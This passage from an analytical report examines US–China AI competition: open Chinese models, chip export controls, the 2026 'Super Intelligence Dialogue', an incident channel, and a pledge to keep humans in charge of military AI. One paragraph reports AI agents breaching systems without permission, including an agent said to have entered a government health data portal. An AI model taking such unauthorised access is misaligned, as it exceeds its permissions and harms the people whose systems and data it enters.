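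The growth of open models, whose weights anybody can download and run, further complicates the question. Many leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights. According to Dawn, the Chinese government has adopted DeepSeek's models as part of what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". Bessent told an American interviewer in November 2026 that the number of foreign models was rising fast and that most were Chinese (Frudd).

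The controls may have encouraged this. A company that is short of chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but it can give its model away and let them run it on their own hardware. A shortage of computing power also gives developers a reason to make models efficient. But Chinese companies would have had other reasons to publish their models, such as winning users who would never send their data to a server in China, and some American companies publish models too. The controls came at about the same time as a worldwide boom in AI, so it is very hard to say how many of these models would exist without the controls.

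Open models change the race regardless of what led to their release. Each one lets every other developer start from the same point, which narrows the gap between first and second place and allows more teams to take part. Both effects increase the danger in the race model. Export licensing can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Beijing can't cut off foreign customers who use open Chinese models either, which may be why governments outside the two superpowers like them.

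The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who say they are short of chips. But those developers still produce strong models, and the controls may have made China more determined to make its own chips, so the American lead looks temporary. A temporary lead can still be valuable if it comes at the right time and the American government uses it to make AI safer before Chinese factories catch up. Nobody in the administration has set out a plan for doing that.

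### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China resumed talks on AI risk in 2026, while American politicians were arguing more loudly than ever that their country had to win. The two sides agreed to extensive discussions but not to restrain themselves. This suggests that rivalry doesn't make cooperation impossible, but may make it harder to agree on restraint.

#### What they agreed in September

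The US and Chinese governments last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start another. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents there had been. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

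Xi came to Washington on 24 September, and the White House announced the results late the following night (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The White House didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

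Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. The attack on Hugging Face was one such case, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

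Triolo also pointed out that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before either could share that information with the other. The United States has no such federal rule. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents of similar bills have argued for years that such duties would help China, and this argument has helped prevent the kind of law that the agreement with China needs. Until Congress passes one, American officials can tell Beijing only what companies volunteer or what officials find out themselves.

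#### What Bessent said in November

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

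Exchanging testing methods would be the most useful part of this agenda for people who worry about accidents. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Both kinds of information make a dangerous technology safer without making it more powerful. Testing methods are not quite as safe to share, because a rival could use a good test of whether a model can write malware to measure how well its own models do. Sharing test results would be more sensitive still.

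Bessent's plan is also hard to reconcile with the secrecy of the testing institutes described earlier, because governments that treat testing as intelligence work will be reluctant to tell a rival how they do it.

#### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect the same day. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Even so, the Chinese account of the meeting was warm. It reported promises of more cooperation on AI, and Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

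The next day Bessent announced something more specific: the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only something like a missile strike or an invasion. Bessent repeated the narrower promise, saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

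A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Verifying it would be difficult. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon that needs a person's permission may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement applies to more kinds of force, but its terms are vaguer.

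Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he has not said what they are. He later said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he wouldn't accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd).

#### Whether either side accepted limits

Neither government agreed to inspections or to limits on how powerful a model its companies may train, when they may release it or how many chips they may use. The pledge on military AI comes closest to a limit, but without a published text or a definition of a major action, no one could prove that either side had broken it. Both militaries can carry on with their plans. On 30 September, between the two summits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator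 Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced bills in June to preserve human accountability for such weapons, but Congress has not passed them.

Bessent says the agreement does not conflict with the race, because a promise about human involvement has "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times). That may be why the two sides could agree. An army loses little by keeping a general in charge of a major operation, and a government loses nothing by promising to telephone after an accident. Under a limit on training, each side would have to give up part of its lead or its chance of catching up. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because the United States is ahead and China believes it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

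The dialogue also weakens the case that rivalry talk makes a race more dangerous. Trump has repeatedly told Americans that they must win, but he still met Xi three times in a year and discussed safety. The chip controls did not stop Xi from taking part either, although they gave his officials a reason to protest. Perhaps both leaders discount what the other says in public. If so, rivalry talk has raised enmity between the governments less than the critics feared.

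But hostility between governments affects safety only by changing what developers do, and there is no sign yet that the talks have changed developers' behavior. American companies have been hearing since 2018 that careful rules would help China. A developer who believed what Bessent said in November would conclude that the government wanted it to stay at the frontier, and would find no request to slow down in the agreements with China.
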